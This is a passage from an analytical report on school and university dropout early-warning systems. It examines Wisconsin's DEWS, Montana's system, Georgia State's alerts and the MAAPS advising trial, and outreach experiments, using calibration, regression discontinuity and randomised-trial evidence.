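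Rising graduation rates are another possible explanation. Every model learned from students several years older than the ones it scored, so its scores will be too low if more students graduate each year. Wisconsin's rate has been rising lately and reached 92% in 2024–25, the highest since the state adopted its present measure in 2009–10, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI’s WISEdash Public Portal*. But an increase of a few points statewide could not turn a 35% chance of graduating into an 80% chance unless low-scoring students accounted for most of the increase. An increase that kept students in the same order of risk would also have little effect on the AUC.

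The remaining explanation is error in the model, for which there is some direct evidence. Perdomo and colleagues fitted a new model to 80% of the students in the four cohorts, using the same features as DEWS, and tested it on the other 20%. Its AUC was 0.86. If help had only narrowed the gap between high-risk and low-risk students, a new model could not have recovered the lost accuracy. In the example of the 1,000 students, help for the flagged group cut the AUC to 0.70, and refitting would not have raised it, because the flagged students were still the riskier group. In Wisconsin, the new model ranked students better on the same recorded outcomes, so DEWS must have ranked many of them in the wrong order.

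This doesn't rule out an effect from help. Some schools may have helped their flagged students much more than others did, which would have changed how students ranked by risk in a way that a new model could learn. The new model's task was also easier because it was trained and tested on students from the same years, whereas DEWS predicted several years ahead. Some of what looks like poor modelling may therefore come from using old data. Still, error of one kind or another probably explains most of the gap.

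This conclusion depends on the size of the discrepancy, the login records and the refitted model. The accuracy figures alone would not support it, because effective help and a model that overstates risk can produce identical records, as in the example of the 1,000 students. A rise in graduation rates since the training cohorts were in school can also produce those records.

A record of who received help would make it easier to tell these explanations apart. So would checking calibration separately in districts where nobody opened the scores, because unseen scores can't affect outcomes. But those districts differ from the rest, and many are small and rural, with teachers who already know every student.

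### Students on either side of the cut-off

Perdomo and colleagues tested the effect of the labels with a regression discontinuity, a design that compares people just above and just below a cut-off. A student whose score plus margin came to 78.4 was labelled high risk, and one at 78.6 was labelled moderate risk. The two students should otherwise be similar. If students just below the cut-off graduate more often than those just above it, the label is the likely reason.

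The method works without any record of the help, and even if the model is badly calibrated, because it never compares a score with an outcome. It requires only that students' chances of graduating change smoothly with the score and would not jump at 78.5 for some other reason.

To estimate the jump, Perdomo and colleagues took students within one point of the cut-off and fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side. With scores written as fractions, the equation is

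Y = α + τD + γ(u − 0.785) + β(u − 0.785)D

where Y is 1 if the student graduates on time and 0 otherwise, u is the score plus its margin, and D is 1 for students below the cut-off, who got the high-risk label. The slope is γ above the cut-off and γ + β below it. The effect of the label is τ, the vertical gap between the two lines where they meet the cut-off. Fitting lines matters because students with lower scores graduate less often anyway, and a simple comparison of averages would count that against the label.

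| Comparison | Students | Estimated effect on graduation (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk, within 1 point | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Same, within 0.5 points | 952 | +5.7 | −4.0 to 15.5 |
| Same, within 2 points | 3,461 | +2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 |
| Same, within 1 point, girls only | 782 | −0.1 | −10 to 10 |
| Same, within 1 point, non-White students only | 1,086 | +1.8 | −7.0 to 10.7 |
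| Same, within 1 point, students with free or cheaper lunches only | 1,476 | +2.8 | −5.0 to 10.6 |
| Low to moderate risk, within 1 point | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |

The main estimate is that changing a student's label from moderate to high risk raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points. That would be a large benefit, about equal to the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the confidence interval runs from slight harm to a very large benefit. An interval at the much weaker 75% level excludes zero, which justifies little more than running a better study.

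The study was also too small to show whether the label helps students graduate. The width of the interval implies a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the true effect would have to be nearly 10 points for a study like this to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the label helped five more students in every hundred to graduate, a study of this size would usually not find a statistically significant effect.

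The data passed the standard checks. Students did not bunch on one side of the cut-off, as they might if somebody had been adjusting scores, and those on either side had similar attendance, family income and race. Perdomo and colleagues describe the results as largely insensitive to the range of scores they used. The conclusion does hold for every range they tried, since all the intervals include zero, but the estimate halves when the range doubles. The estimates for girls, non-White students and poorer students are all below the overall figure. Nearly all of the apparent benefit must therefore come from boys, for whom it would be about 8 points, though with samples this small the pattern could easily be chance.

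Even a precise estimate would apply only to students near the cut-off, who had scores of about 75. A school could not use it to judge whether the label helped a student with a score of 35, who may need more help and a different kind. The estimate also doesn't measure the effect of having DEWS at all, because counsellors could see the scores of students on both sides of the cut-off. A counsellor who ignored the labels and used only the scores would treat students with 75.4 and 75.6 alike, and the jump at the cut-off would be zero even if the system was helping both students.

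The comparison can also exaggerate the label's effect. If a school can tutor only a few students, one who narrowly gets the label may take a place from one who narrowly misses it. The difference in their outcomes would then include the second student's loss, and the school as a whole would gain less than the estimate suggests.

Perdomo and colleagues also had limited evidence of which schools were using the scores. They included only districts that logged in at least once a year, but the login records begin in 2018. The students they studied were in eighth grade between 2013–14 and 2016–17, so most had entered high school before the records start. Some districts may have started using the system too late to help these students, which would pull the estimate towards zero.

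Perdomo and colleagues tried a second test that does not depend on the cut-off. If the scores changed what happened to students, then adding a student's old score should improve a prediction of graduation that already uses all the features behind that score. Adding the scores barely changed the AUC, which was 0.863 with them and 0.862 without. But the test has little power. A score is calculated from the features, so it adds information only because the formula changed slightly from year to year, and they acknowledge that this variation may have been too small to reveal an effect.

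### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also argue that Wisconsin may not have needed individual scores at all. They trained two models on about 160,000 students and tested them on about 40,000. One used all the available data about each student. The other used only facts about the school and district, such as average test scores, spending per pupil and local incomes, so it gave students in the same school and year group the same score.

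They then looked at the 11% of students each model rated most at risk, because DEWS labeled 11% of students high-risk. Of the students chosen with individual data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those chosen with school and district data. The second model is less accurate, but both groups' graduation rates are far below the state average.

Suppose some form of support raises any student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, as long as the chance is not already above 95%. With about 65,000 students in each grade, supporting 11% of them would produce roughly 360 more graduates a year, whether those students started with a 61% chance or a 68% chance. The choice between these groups would also make no difference for any other fixed effect in the range that the regression discontinuity could not exclude.

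School data works this well because Wisconsin's districts are so segregated. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools produce 10% of its dropouts. In those five, graduation rates are close to 70%, over two thirds of students are Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualify for free or cheaper lunches. Students within a school tend to resemble each other in income, race and test scores, so individual data adds less than one might expect. By the reported improvement from adding it, the school and district model had an AUC of about 0.80, the same as DEWS had in live use. (The comparison flatters the simpler model, which was tested on the same cohorts it learned from.)

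This result depends mainly on the assumption that help adds the same number of points to every student's chance of graduating. If help instead halved each student's risk of not graduating, 19.5 more students out of every 100 would graduate in the first group and 16 in the second. Individual scores would then yield about 22% more additional graduates, or around 250 students a year. Perdomo and colleagues see no reason to expect help to work better for one group than for the other, and suggest that students in the second group may respond better because they have higher attendance and test scores. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Their 5-point estimate also comes from students near the old cut-off, while many students in both groups are at much higher risk.

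Targeting by school misses some students at risk of dropping out, which the totals don't show. About 10% of the students in the test data had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the individual model but attended schools that the other model would not select. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these schools are better funded and have fewer struggling students, so staff have more time for each of them. Targeting schools also lets a state pay for smaller classes or better buildings, which it cannot provide to individual students, and avoids labeling anyone.

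*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* warns against applying its result to places with a different geography, such as New York City. A later theoretical model by Shirali, Abebe and Hardt gives a more general condition. According to its summary on the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Social Foundations of Computation* page, allocating help does not generally need accurate individual predictions unless the budget is high and inequality is low. Wisconsin is far from that exception because it has a small budget and wide inequality.

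### False alarms and race

In April 2023 The Markup reported that DEWS was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. Similarly, Perdomo and colleagues found that just under 70% of high-risk students graduated. This does not by itself show that the system was bad, because the high-risk label covered anyone with a score below about 75.5. If every flagged student had a true 75% chance of graduating, a model that estimated those chances perfectly would still be "wrong" about three quarters of them.

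The reporter, Todd Feathers, partly acknowledged this in an interview, PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System* (2023), when he explained that the state had chosen to accept many false alarms to miss fewer dropouts. The real fault is lower on the scale, where students with scores of 35 or 60 graduated about 80% of the time.

The interviewer, Frederica Freyberg, then asked whether the predictions might have been wrong because the students had received help. Feathers answered that the Berkeley researchers had tested for this and found no impact on graduation. Their published result is less definite, and The Markup later described it more carefully. By September, García Mathewson (2023) wrote in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that the researchers could not rule out an increase of zero.

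A better answer to Freyberg's question starts by supposing that the label raised graduation by 4.8 points for every flagged student, including those far from the cut-off. About 70 in every 100 flagged students graduated, and about 65 of them would then have graduated anyway. Even at the top of the confidence interval, help would account for only 12 of the 70. Most of the false alarms, the flagged students who graduated, would therefore have graduated without any help.

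The Markup also reported that false alarms were more common for Black and Hispanic students than for White students, and that the state had known since 2021 that the predictions were unfair. The difference in false alarms seems to contradict Perdomo and colleagues' finding that the scores were more accurate for students who were not White. Both can be true if The Markup counted the share of eventual graduates who had been flagged.

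This example uses invented numbers for two groups of 1,000 students each. In the first group, 750 students graduate, and the system flags 350 students as high-risk, of whom 200 graduate. In the second, 940 graduate, and the system flags 60, of whom 40 graduate. Flags are correct 43% of the time in the first group and 33% of the time in the second. But 27% of graduates in the first group had been flagged, compared with 4% in the second. A counsellor deciding how seriously to take a flag would care about how often flags are correct, while a student who graduated after being flagged would care about how often graduates are flagged.

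Students interviewed by The Markup found the labels stigmatising, but they had not known that DEWS existed, so any harm from the labels more likely came through the expectations of staff. Feathers pointed out that ninth-graders arrive in a building where no adult knows them, and the label may be the first thing a teacher sees about them. The regression discontinuity measures the label's net effect, which is any help minus any harm from stigma. Its lower limit of −2.0 points makes a large net harm unlikely for students near the cut-off, although the limit for non-White students alone is −7.0.

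Asked whether DEWS was racist, the department's spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, said that it was not and called it "math that reflects our systems". She argued that the department needed such tools because the education system was systemically racist. She later told The Markup that it had misunderstood how DEWS worked, but did not explain what it had misunderstood. The department told PBS Wisconsin that it wished it did not need the labels, but that schools had to identify students to help them.

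Civil rights lawyers raised a different objection, to the use of race. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told García Mathewson that government may use race only in a way that is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing dropout seems to be such an interest, but it can't justify using race if the system doesn't prevent any dropouts. On this view, an uncertain estimate of the system's effect is a problem for the state because it has to justify using race, whereas a school might reasonably keep a cheap tool despite the same uncertainty.

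The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. In its letter to districts, the department called this a pause to explore tools that would better meet the needs of staff and students, and did not mention race or the evaluation. It paused a companion system for college and career readiness at the same time. In August 2026 the department still said on its website that it was evaluating the future of both. Districts can still use other state dashboards, including one on absenteeism, and the department told them to rely on local data to prevent dropout.

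### Evidence from other schools

Randomised trials avoid most of these difficulties, but the two school trials that Bowers describes did not follow students long enough to show much about graduation. Faria and colleagues ran one in 2014 with about 38,000 students at 73 schools in three Midwestern states. It found no effect on suspensions, and the schools had serious trouble putting the system into practice in the single year of the study. Mac Iver and colleagues ran the other in 41 high schools for two years. Both programmes improved attendance. Either may have done more for graduation than these early results suggest, or the better attendance may not have led more students to graduate.

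Montana has a longer record, but without random assignment. The state piloted its system in 2012 and opened it to every district in 2015. The system flags students as "at risk" at a 15% chance of dropping out and as "extremely at risk" at 35%. It does not use race, income or disability. Clausen, Stoddard and Hill (2026), in *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention*, studied students who started ninth grade between 2007 and 2017, and compared those whose schools had entered them into the system with those whose schools had not.

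Students with a score were 3 percentage points more likely to graduate, after adjusting for student characteristics, changes over time and stable differences between schools. Without most of those adjustments, the difference was 0.9 points and not statistically significant. Clausen and colleagues take this to mean that schools tended to score students who were already less likely to graduate.

The bias may also run the other way. A student has to be enrolled when the school uploads its data, so one who drops out in September may never get a score that year. This would make scored students look more successful, for the same reason that Purdue's students with two Signals courses did. Clausen and colleagues also compared whole schools, which removes this problem because it ignores whether each student had a score. In schools that uploaded data several times a year, the graduation rate was 0.8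 points higher than expected. Across all schools that used the system, it was 0.4 points higher, which was not statistically significant. The smaller figures could mean that the 3 points were partly an artefact, or that some students in these schools never received a score.

Even the 0.8 points may have little to do with the predictions, because schools chose how heavily to use them. Schools that used them heavily tended to be larger and to serve poorer communities. According to interviews, their principals were more likely to have championed the system, shared the data with teachers and set up a formal team to act on it. The state also gave some schools one-to-one coaching. Adjusting for stable differences between schools removes the effect of size or long-standing poverty, but not the effect of anything that changes when the scores arrive. For example, if a new principal started checking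 the scores every quarter and also hired another counsellor, the result would look the same even if the counsellor were responsible for all of the improvement.

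## Georgia State and the eleven-university advising trial

Georgia State University in Atlanta changed its software and its staffing at the same time. Its graduation rate rose and other universities took it as a model, but nobody could tell how much the software's alerts had contributed. In 2016, Georgia State and ten other universities began a randomised trial of intensive, alert-driven advising.

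### The rise in graduation rates

Georgia State introduced its alert system, GPS (for Graduation and Progression Success), in 2012. According to Georgia State University's *Advisement GPS* (2014), the system tracked all 24,000 undergraduates daily and had more than 700 alerts, based on over 2 million past grades. AGB (2019), an association of university governing boards, counted 800 risk indicators and wrote that the system updated students' grades nightly and notified advisers. Advisers also saw a score predicting whether each student would graduate on time, according to *Your data says a lot about you*, an article in the student newspaper, the Georgia State Signal.

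Georgia State's graduation rate rose about 22 percentage points in a decade, to 53%, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Georgia State University in Atlanta*. Over the same period, the share of students with Pell grants, the main federal grants for low-income students, doubled to just over half. Some press coverage credited the technology, as in Axios' *How a chatbot boosted graduation rates at Georgia State* (2019).

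Most of the rise in Georgia State's graduation rate came before the alerts. WTOP's *Colleges Raise Graduation Rates With New Statistical Tools* (2016) puts the increase since the system began at six points, to 54%. Even those six points are hard to attribute to the alerts, because a six-year graduation rate published in 2016 describes students who entered in about 2010, two years before the first alert. The university also cut the number of students per adviser from 700 to 300, as Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues note in *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), and gave small grants to students with unpaid bills. Ithaka S+R's *Building a Pathway to Student Success at Georgia State University*, a case study by a nonprofit research group, concludes that no single initiative was responsible.

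### Who took part and what they received

The trial was called Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success, or MAAPS. All eleven universities, including Purdue, were large public institutions. New students were eligible if they qualified for a Pell grant or were the first in their family to go to college. Eligibility did not depend on risk scores.

Ithaka S+R, which evaluated the trial, randomly assigned students within each university (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023, *MAAPS Advising Experiment*). After removing those who proved ineligible or never enrolled, the evaluators had 10,489 students, with 5,239 in the treatment group and 5,250 in the control group. They analysed results for 10,037, leaving out students who had opted out or died.

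Each treatment student got a dedicated MAAPS adviser, who usually had no more than 150 students at the outset. The adviser was supposed to do three things:

- build a term-by-term plan of the courses the student needed, and discuss it with them at least once a year
- watch for alerts, such as a grade too low for the student's major or a dropped course that threatened their financial aid
- contact the student promptly when an alert appeared, and decide what help to offer

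Control students received their university's usual advising. Their advisers typically had more students than MAAPS advisers, held shorter meetings, sent fewer messages and made less use of current grades to decide whom to contact. Treatment students could also use the usual advising, so the trial measured the effect of adding MAAPS to existing support. It could not show how much Georgia State's original alerts had contributed to the university's earlier gains.

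### Results after six years

The evaluators counted degrees from any university, so a student who transferred and graduated elsewhere did not count as a dropout. They also measured persistence, defined as having a degree or still being enrolled at least half-time in spring 2022. They compared everyone assigned to MAAPS with everyone assigned to the control group, whether or not the students met their advisers. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the programme had no effect.

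| Students analysed | Outcome | Control | MAAPS | Difference (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven universities (10,037) | Graduated | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.69 |
| All eleven universities (10,037) | Persisted | 77% | 76% | −1 | 0.11 |
| Georgia State (964) | Graduated | 61% | 68% | +7 | 0.018 |
| Georgia State (964) | Persisted | 72% | 77% | +4 | 0.12 |
| California, Riverside (995) | Graduated | 78% | 77% | −1 | 0.72 |
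| California, Riverside (995) | Persisted | 85% | 80% | −5 | 0.060 |

(Some differences do not match the percentages exactly because of rounding.)

MAAPS had no significant effect overall. With this many students, the margin of error for graduation is about 2 points either way, so the trial rules out a large average benefit. Arnold Ventures, which helped fund the trial, judges it well conducted in *Long term follow up of a randomized controlled trial*, although the evaluators registered their analysis plan only after publishing two-year results.

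Almost all of the gain at Georgia State was among Black students, of whom 70% graduated with MAAPS and 55% without it. For other students, the figures were 69% and 68%. Black students in the treatment group had about 10% more contacts with advisers, which Rossman and colleagues offer as a partial explanation. But such a small difference in contact could hardly explain why the effect was 15 points for Black students and 1 point for others. The evaluators began analysing Black students separately only after the trial was under way, so another study would need to confirm the result.

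### Why Georgia State might differ

Rossman and colleagues suggest that MAAPS failed at the ten universities other than Georgia State partly because it ran there for only three years, until spring 2019, when the main grant funding ended. They say in their summary that Georgia State ran it for six years, but elsewhere in the report they give spring 2020 as the end, which would make it four.

The extra years cannot explain how the difference began. After the first year, when all eleven universities were running the programme, the average grade of Georgia State's treatment group was already 0.17 points higher than that of its control group (p = 0.001), on a scale where an A is about 4. Ithaka S+R, which reported this in 2019, found no effect across the universities as a whole. Georgia State's gap was almost the same after four years, at 0.16 points. Longer support may still have helped students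 turn better grades into degrees. *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Alamuddin and colleagues, 2021), the four-year report, found a graduation difference of 4 percentage points, which was not significant. Two years later, the difference had grown to 7 points.

Small caseloads are a better explanation, since they were part of the design and many universities failed to maintain them. Six universities lost advisers or other staff by the end of the second year, which pushed caseloads far above 150. Yet Georgia State's MAAPS advisers did not contact their students more often than MAAPS advisers at the other universities did. Rossman and colleagues put more weight on the quality of Georgia State's alerts and on each student having only one adviser. At eight universities, students kept a departmental adviser and also got a MAAPS adviser, and some preferred the departmental adviser or did not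 understand what the MAAPS adviser was for. At four universities, between a third and half of treatment students had not met their MAAPS adviser in person after two years.

One other university gave each student a single adviser but saw no benefit. It had two MAAPS advisers for most of the trial instead of the planned three, and its alerts started late. With so few universities, no one can tell which of these differences mattered.

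The pandemic does little to explain the lack of an overall effect. It began in early 2020, after the other ten universities had stopped providing MAAPS, so it could not have disrupted the programme there. It may have erased earlier benefits, but the overall results had already shown no effect after one, two and two and a half years.

### How much could be chance

The evaluators tested two outcomes at each of eleven universities and called a result significant if its p-value was below 0.10. They did not correct for the number of universities. If MAAPS had no effect at any university, about two of the 22 tests would be expected to pass by chance. Two did, one showing a benefit and the other harm.

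The result at Riverside could easily be due to chance. If there were no real effects at any of the eleven universities, there would still be about a 50% chance that at least one would have a persistence result this extreme. The difference also came largely from the small number of students still enrolled without a degree in spring 2022, 38 in the control group and 20 in the treatment group. The analysis was missing 10% of Riverside's treatment students and 7% of its controls, which could have made the groups slightly different.

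Georgia State's graduation result is less likely to be chance, but a result this extreme would still occur by chance at one or more of eleven universities about 18% of the time. At the other ten, the estimated effects on graduation ranged from −4 to +2 points. Cochran's Q, a standard test of whether results vary more than chance would predict, is about 9.5 for the eleven rounded estimates, compared with an expected value of 10 if the true effect was the same everywhere. The test can miss a single real exception, but it provides no evidence of one here.

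Rossman and colleagues compared Georgia State directly with the other ten universities and report a difference of 8 points, with a standard error below 1 point. That standard error is too small, because the estimate for Georgia State alone has a standard error of about 3 points. With a more realistic standard error, the p-value is about 0.01, before any correction for choosing the best result from eleven.

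Georgia State's result deserves more weight than the top result from an arbitrary university would, because Georgia State had designed the programme and already had the advising system that MAAPS required. An observer in 2016 would probably have picked it as the likeliest to succeed. The early improvement in grades also supports a real effect, but it is not independent of the graduation result, since a treatment group that happened to contain stronger students would do better on both. A real benefit at Georgia State seems more likely than not, but it was probably smaller than 7 points, because the largest of eleven estimates is usually partly due to luck.

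Early results at other universities in the trial could easily mislead. As of autumn 2019, the University Innovation Alliance's *Proactive Advising* page listed positive results at five campuses. It described the results at three of them as statistically significant and noted that these three had carried out the programme most faithfully. Two of the three were presumably Oregon State, where treatment students had earned more credits (p = 0.10), and Purdue, where they had slightly better grades (p = 0.09). Both differences had faded by the end of the fourth year. They may have been real benefits that ended with the programme, but with four outcomes at eleven universities, about four p-values of 0.10 or less would be expected by chance.

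### Using the control group to check a risk model

A trial like MAAPS can also test a risk model. In the example of 1,000 students, the college helped all 200 flagged students, so it could not check the model's estimate that each had a 50% risk of leaving. Suppose the college instead helps a random 100 of the 200. If 50 of the unhelped students leave and 25 of the helped ones do, the model's estimate was right and the help halved the risk. If 25 leave in each group, the model's estimate was twice the true risk and the help had no effect.

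MAAPS is especially suitable because its eligibility rule did not select students by risk score, so the control groups should include students at every level of risk. An analyst could compare control students' scores with their outcomes to measure calibration, precision, recall and AUC among students who did not get the extra help. A trial limited to flagged students could not measure recall, because it would miss the unflagged students who left. The results from MAAPS would apply only to low-income and first-generation students, but random assignment would guarantee overlap between the treatment and control groups.

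This check needs the scores that advisers saw at the time. Schechtman and colleagues had detailed records from Georgia State's part of the trial, but they did not have access to those scores or to the details of the model. Researchers could fit a new model to the old student records and test it on the controls, but that would show only how well the new model worked.

Control students at Georgia State also received data-based outreach, though less intensively. If their advisers acted on the same warnings, the controls' outcomes show what happens without MAAPS, but not what would have happened if nobody had acted on the warnings.

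Pooling the universities' data would not solve this, because they had different alert systems and a few had no working system for the first half of the programme. A check of Georgia State's model would have had to rely on the university's 476 analysed controls.

### What advisers knew that the records did not

The trial randomly assigned some students a MAAPS adviser, but advisers chose what to do for each student. Schechtman and colleagues studied those choices using four years of logs from Georgia State, in which five advisers recorded 5,269 meetings. For each meeting, advisers ticked which of 20 listed interventions they had used, such as correcting a schedule or suggesting career counselling. They also wrote 1,888 comments.

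One comment describes a student whose health condition made long walks difficult, so the adviser looked for classes close together. Another describes a student who was staying with friends and relatives because the family had no permanent home. An algorithm that uses grades and enrolment records would probably have neither fact in its data, although either could affect whether a student stays enrolled.

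Schechtman and colleagues call an action "expertly targeted" if it meets three conditions. It must improve the student's outcome, the adviser must have chosen it because of information the algorithm lacked, and it must work better for that student because of that information. Recommending the same easy course to every student would fail the second condition even if they all got an A.

Their test looks for a statistical trace of such targeting. Let A be whether the adviser took an action, Y the student's later outcome and X the information available to an algorithm. If advisers neither used extra information nor changed outcomes, A should be unrelated to Y among students with the same X. Statisticians write this as

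A ⊥ Y | X

To check it, the researchers paired students with nearly identical characteristics at enrolment, including high school grades, test scores and family income but not race. They gave each pair a 50% chance of having the two students' values of A swapped, and repeated this to produce 1,000 altered datasets. If A and Y are unrelated given X, swapping should make no systematic difference. An intervention passes the test if actions match outcomes more closely in the real data than in nearly all the altered datasets.

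The researchers also ran the test in reverse to find interventions associated with bad outcomes. An adviser who spots hidden trouble will often intervene with students who then do badly, even if the advice helps them. After data cleaning, 424 students remained, and five interventions passed.

| Intervention | Times used | Students who received it were | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing or reviewing a degree plan | 1,810 | more likely to average 3.5 or above that term | 0.040 |
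| Discussing a recommended schedule | 1,601 | more likely to stay for the next term | 0.040 |
| Telling the student to make an appointment | 1,035 | less likely to average 3.5 or above | 0.040 |
| Warning about progress towards the degree | 666 | less likely to average 3.5 or above | 0.050 |
| Correcting the student's schedule | 503 | less likely to average 3.5 or above | 0.050 |

Together these account for 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions in the cleaned data. Schechtman and colleagues therefore estimate that two in three interventions were plausibly targeted using information the algorithm lacked.

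### Why passing the test is not enough

Expert targeting will leave a relationship between A and Y unless different effects cancel out exactly. With that exception, passing the test is necessary for expert targeting, though the test may miss it in interventions that advisers rarely use. But other causes can produce the same relationship. Schechtman and colleagues prove this by constructing two models of how actions and outcomes arise, one with expert targeting and one without. Because both models generate identical data, no analysis of those data could tell them apart.

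Students who were recommended a schedule were more likely to stay, but student requests, rather than the advice, could easily explain this. Whenever advisers gave a reason in their comments for recommending a schedule, it was that the student had asked to discuss one. A student who asks about next term's classes is probably planning to return, whatever the adviser says.

The algorithm in the test also has less information than the real one had. X contains only what Georgia State knew at enrolment, plus the term, whereas the actual alerts used grades updated every night. An adviser who warned a second-year student about poor progress may just have been responding to a failed course in the student's record. The researchers acknowledge that their test was not designed for records that change over time. Without the historical scores, they could not check how much advisers knew beyond what the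 system had already shown them.

The two-in-three figure is also generous because it counts every use of an intervention that passed, including routine uses. Some of the results also depend on which students are included. The schedule recommendation no longer passed when the researchers left out students assigned to an adviser with unreliable logs, and without it the share falls to just under half. Schedule corrections and progress warnings no longer passed when they included students with missing transfer status. None of the 20 interventions passed when the researchers compared first-year advising with four-year graduation or persistence.

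The written comments are better evidence that advisers used private information, because advisers sometimes explained their decisions there. They mentioned students' living conditions, family pressure, plans to transfer and worries about particular courses. But the comments are patchy. Advisers reported working on a degree plan in 2,384 meetings but gave a reason for it in their comments on only six.

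### Hidden reasons for helping

Even a modest amount of information known only to advisers can mislead an analyst who has only the records. Suppose 100 students have identical records, but 20 have just lost their housing. Without help, 60% of those 20 would leave, compared with 20% of the other 80. An adviser learns who the 20 are and helps all of them, which cuts their dropout rate to 40%. In the records, 8 of the 20 helped students left (40%), compared with 16 of the other 80 (20%). The help therefore appears to have doubled the risk of leaving, although it kept four students enrolled.

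This is hidden confounding, where something missing from the data affects both which students get help and what happens to them. Motivation may have had this effect at Massey. Matching would not remove it, nor would any other statistical correction that assumes there is no hidden confounding. Adding a few more columns to the database might not be enough either, because advisers gave many reasons for their decisions and learned some of them only through conversation.

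The bias can also make help look more effective than it is, for example when students who already plan to return ask for advice about next term. Both patterns appear in the logs of the same five advisers, so an analyst could not safely assume that the errors are all in the same direction. Schechtman and colleagues recommend that future trials record the algorithm's scores and how advisers used them. They also suggest randomly assigning students to advisers, which would help separate the effect of an adviser's judgement from that of the software.

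## Three trials of outreach: does the student most at risk gain most from help?

MAAPS offered advisers to low-income and first-generation students regardless of their risk scores. Most early warning systems direct help to the students with the highest scores, on the assumption that they have the most to gain. Two European trials tested what happens when a university acts on risk scores. A much larger American trial, of reminders to renew financial aid, had enough students to test whether those at highest risk gain the most.

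### Risk scores for Dutch counsellors

In *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education*, Plak, Cornelisz and colleagues (2022) randomised whether student counsellors at a large Dutch university worked with an early warning system, which gave them risk information about individual students. The system accurately predicted which students were at risk, but counselling that used it did not reduce first-year dropout or improve academic performance.

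The experiment varied what counsellors knew, so it measured what risk information adds to ordinary counselling. The information may have added nothing because counsellors already knew who was struggling, or because they knew of no effective way to help. Plak and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, suggesting that counsellors might also need feedback they can act on and recommended ways of counselling these students. Wisconsin's schools were in much the same position when the state sent them scores and left them to decide how to respond.

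Counselling that kept many at-risk students enrolled would have made the system's predictions look worse. A university that checked only their accuracy would have called the system a success despite its lack of effect.

The researchers could still have missed a small benefit. Even MAAPS, which covered eleven universities, had a margin of error of about 2 points for graduation, and an experiment with first-year students at one university is unlikely to be that precise.

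Two British trials compared ways of contacting flagged students. TASO, a centre that evaluates efforts to widen access to higher education and improve students' results, commissioned them from Nottingham Trent University and Sheffield Hallam University. According to TASO's report on the Nottingham Trent trial, students whose online records showed no engagement got either up to two attempted phone calls, the usual practice, or an e-mail inviting them to request a call. Sheffield Hallam compared a text message and phone call with an e-mail alone. Neither university found a measurable difference in the students' later engagement ratings. These results suggest that calling does little more than an e-mail, but they can't show whether the e-mail helped, because every flagged student got some form of contact.

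### Contact at the Open University

*How Can Predictive Learning Analytics and Motivational Interventions Increase Student Retention* (Herodotou, Naydenova and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial at the Open University, a British university that teaches mainly at a distance. The researchers used a model that estimates each student's chance of still being on a course at the next milestone and of eventually completing it. They took 630 undergraduates with a low predicted chance of completion and randomly assigned 318 to receive motivational contact by text, phone and e-mail, and the other 312 to a control group. Significantly more of the contacted students stayed.

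With groups of this size, a simple comparison of retention rates is statistically significant only if the rates differ by at least 7 or 8 percentage points. If the true effect of a few calls and messages is smaller than that, a trial will reach significance only when chance makes the effect look larger than it is. So the result is better evidence that the contact helped than of how much it helped.

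Susnjak and colleagues give the students' predicted chance of completion as 31–40%, which leaves out both those who would probably finish anyway and those with the poorest prospects. This seems a sensible group in which to look for students whom a phone call could sway. But the trial did not randomise students outside that band, so it cannot show whether a student with a 35% chance of completing gains more from a call than one with a 10% chance.

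### Why risk and benefit can disagree

The individual treatment effect is Y(1) − Y(0), the difference between a student's possible outcomes with and without help. If leaving counts as 1 and staying as 0, the effect is −1 for a student who stays only because of the help, 0 for one who would do the same either way, and +1 for one who leaves only because of the help. A college never sees both outcomes for one student, so it can estimate only the average effect for a group, which is the dropout rate with help minus the dropout rate without it.

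A risk score estimates only Y(0), one of the two terms in this difference. The table below uses invented numbers for three groups of 100 students and two kinds of help.

| Group of 100 students | Leave without help | Leave with tutoring | Kept by tutoring | Leave with a grant | Kept by a grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 80 | 75 | 5 | 50 | 30 |
| Medium risk | 40 | 20 | 20 | 32 | 8 |
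| Low risk | 10 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 1 |

Suppose the college can tutor 100 students. If it ranks students by risk, it tutors the high-risk group and keeps 5 who would have left. If it ranks them by benefit, it tutors the medium-risk group and keeps 20. With grants, the high-risk group should come first under either ranking. A model that predicts the untreated risks perfectly has an AUC of 0.82 for both tutoring and grants, because the AUC depends only on the "leave without help" column.

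Risk limits how many students help can keep enrolled. Only 10 of the low-risk students would have left, so help can prevent at most 10 departures in that group. Within that limit, the benefit depends on whether the help addresses the reason students leave. Many of the high-risk students in this example are short of money, and tutoring does not change that.

Curtin University's *One size doesn't fit all* reports that real students at risk of dropping out also varied in how they responded to support in a national Australian trial. To learn whether the response varies with risk, researchers need a trial that covers students at many levels of risk and is large enough to compare them.

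### Reminders for 53,000 students in New York

American students have to renew their application for federal financial aid every year, using a form called the FAFSA. In 2017 and 2018 the City University of New York and ideas42, a nonprofit that applies behavioural science, tested whether reminders would get more community college students to renew by 30 June, a priority deadline after which they could still apply. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, used the results to ask who should get the reminders if a college cannot or does not want to send them to everyone.

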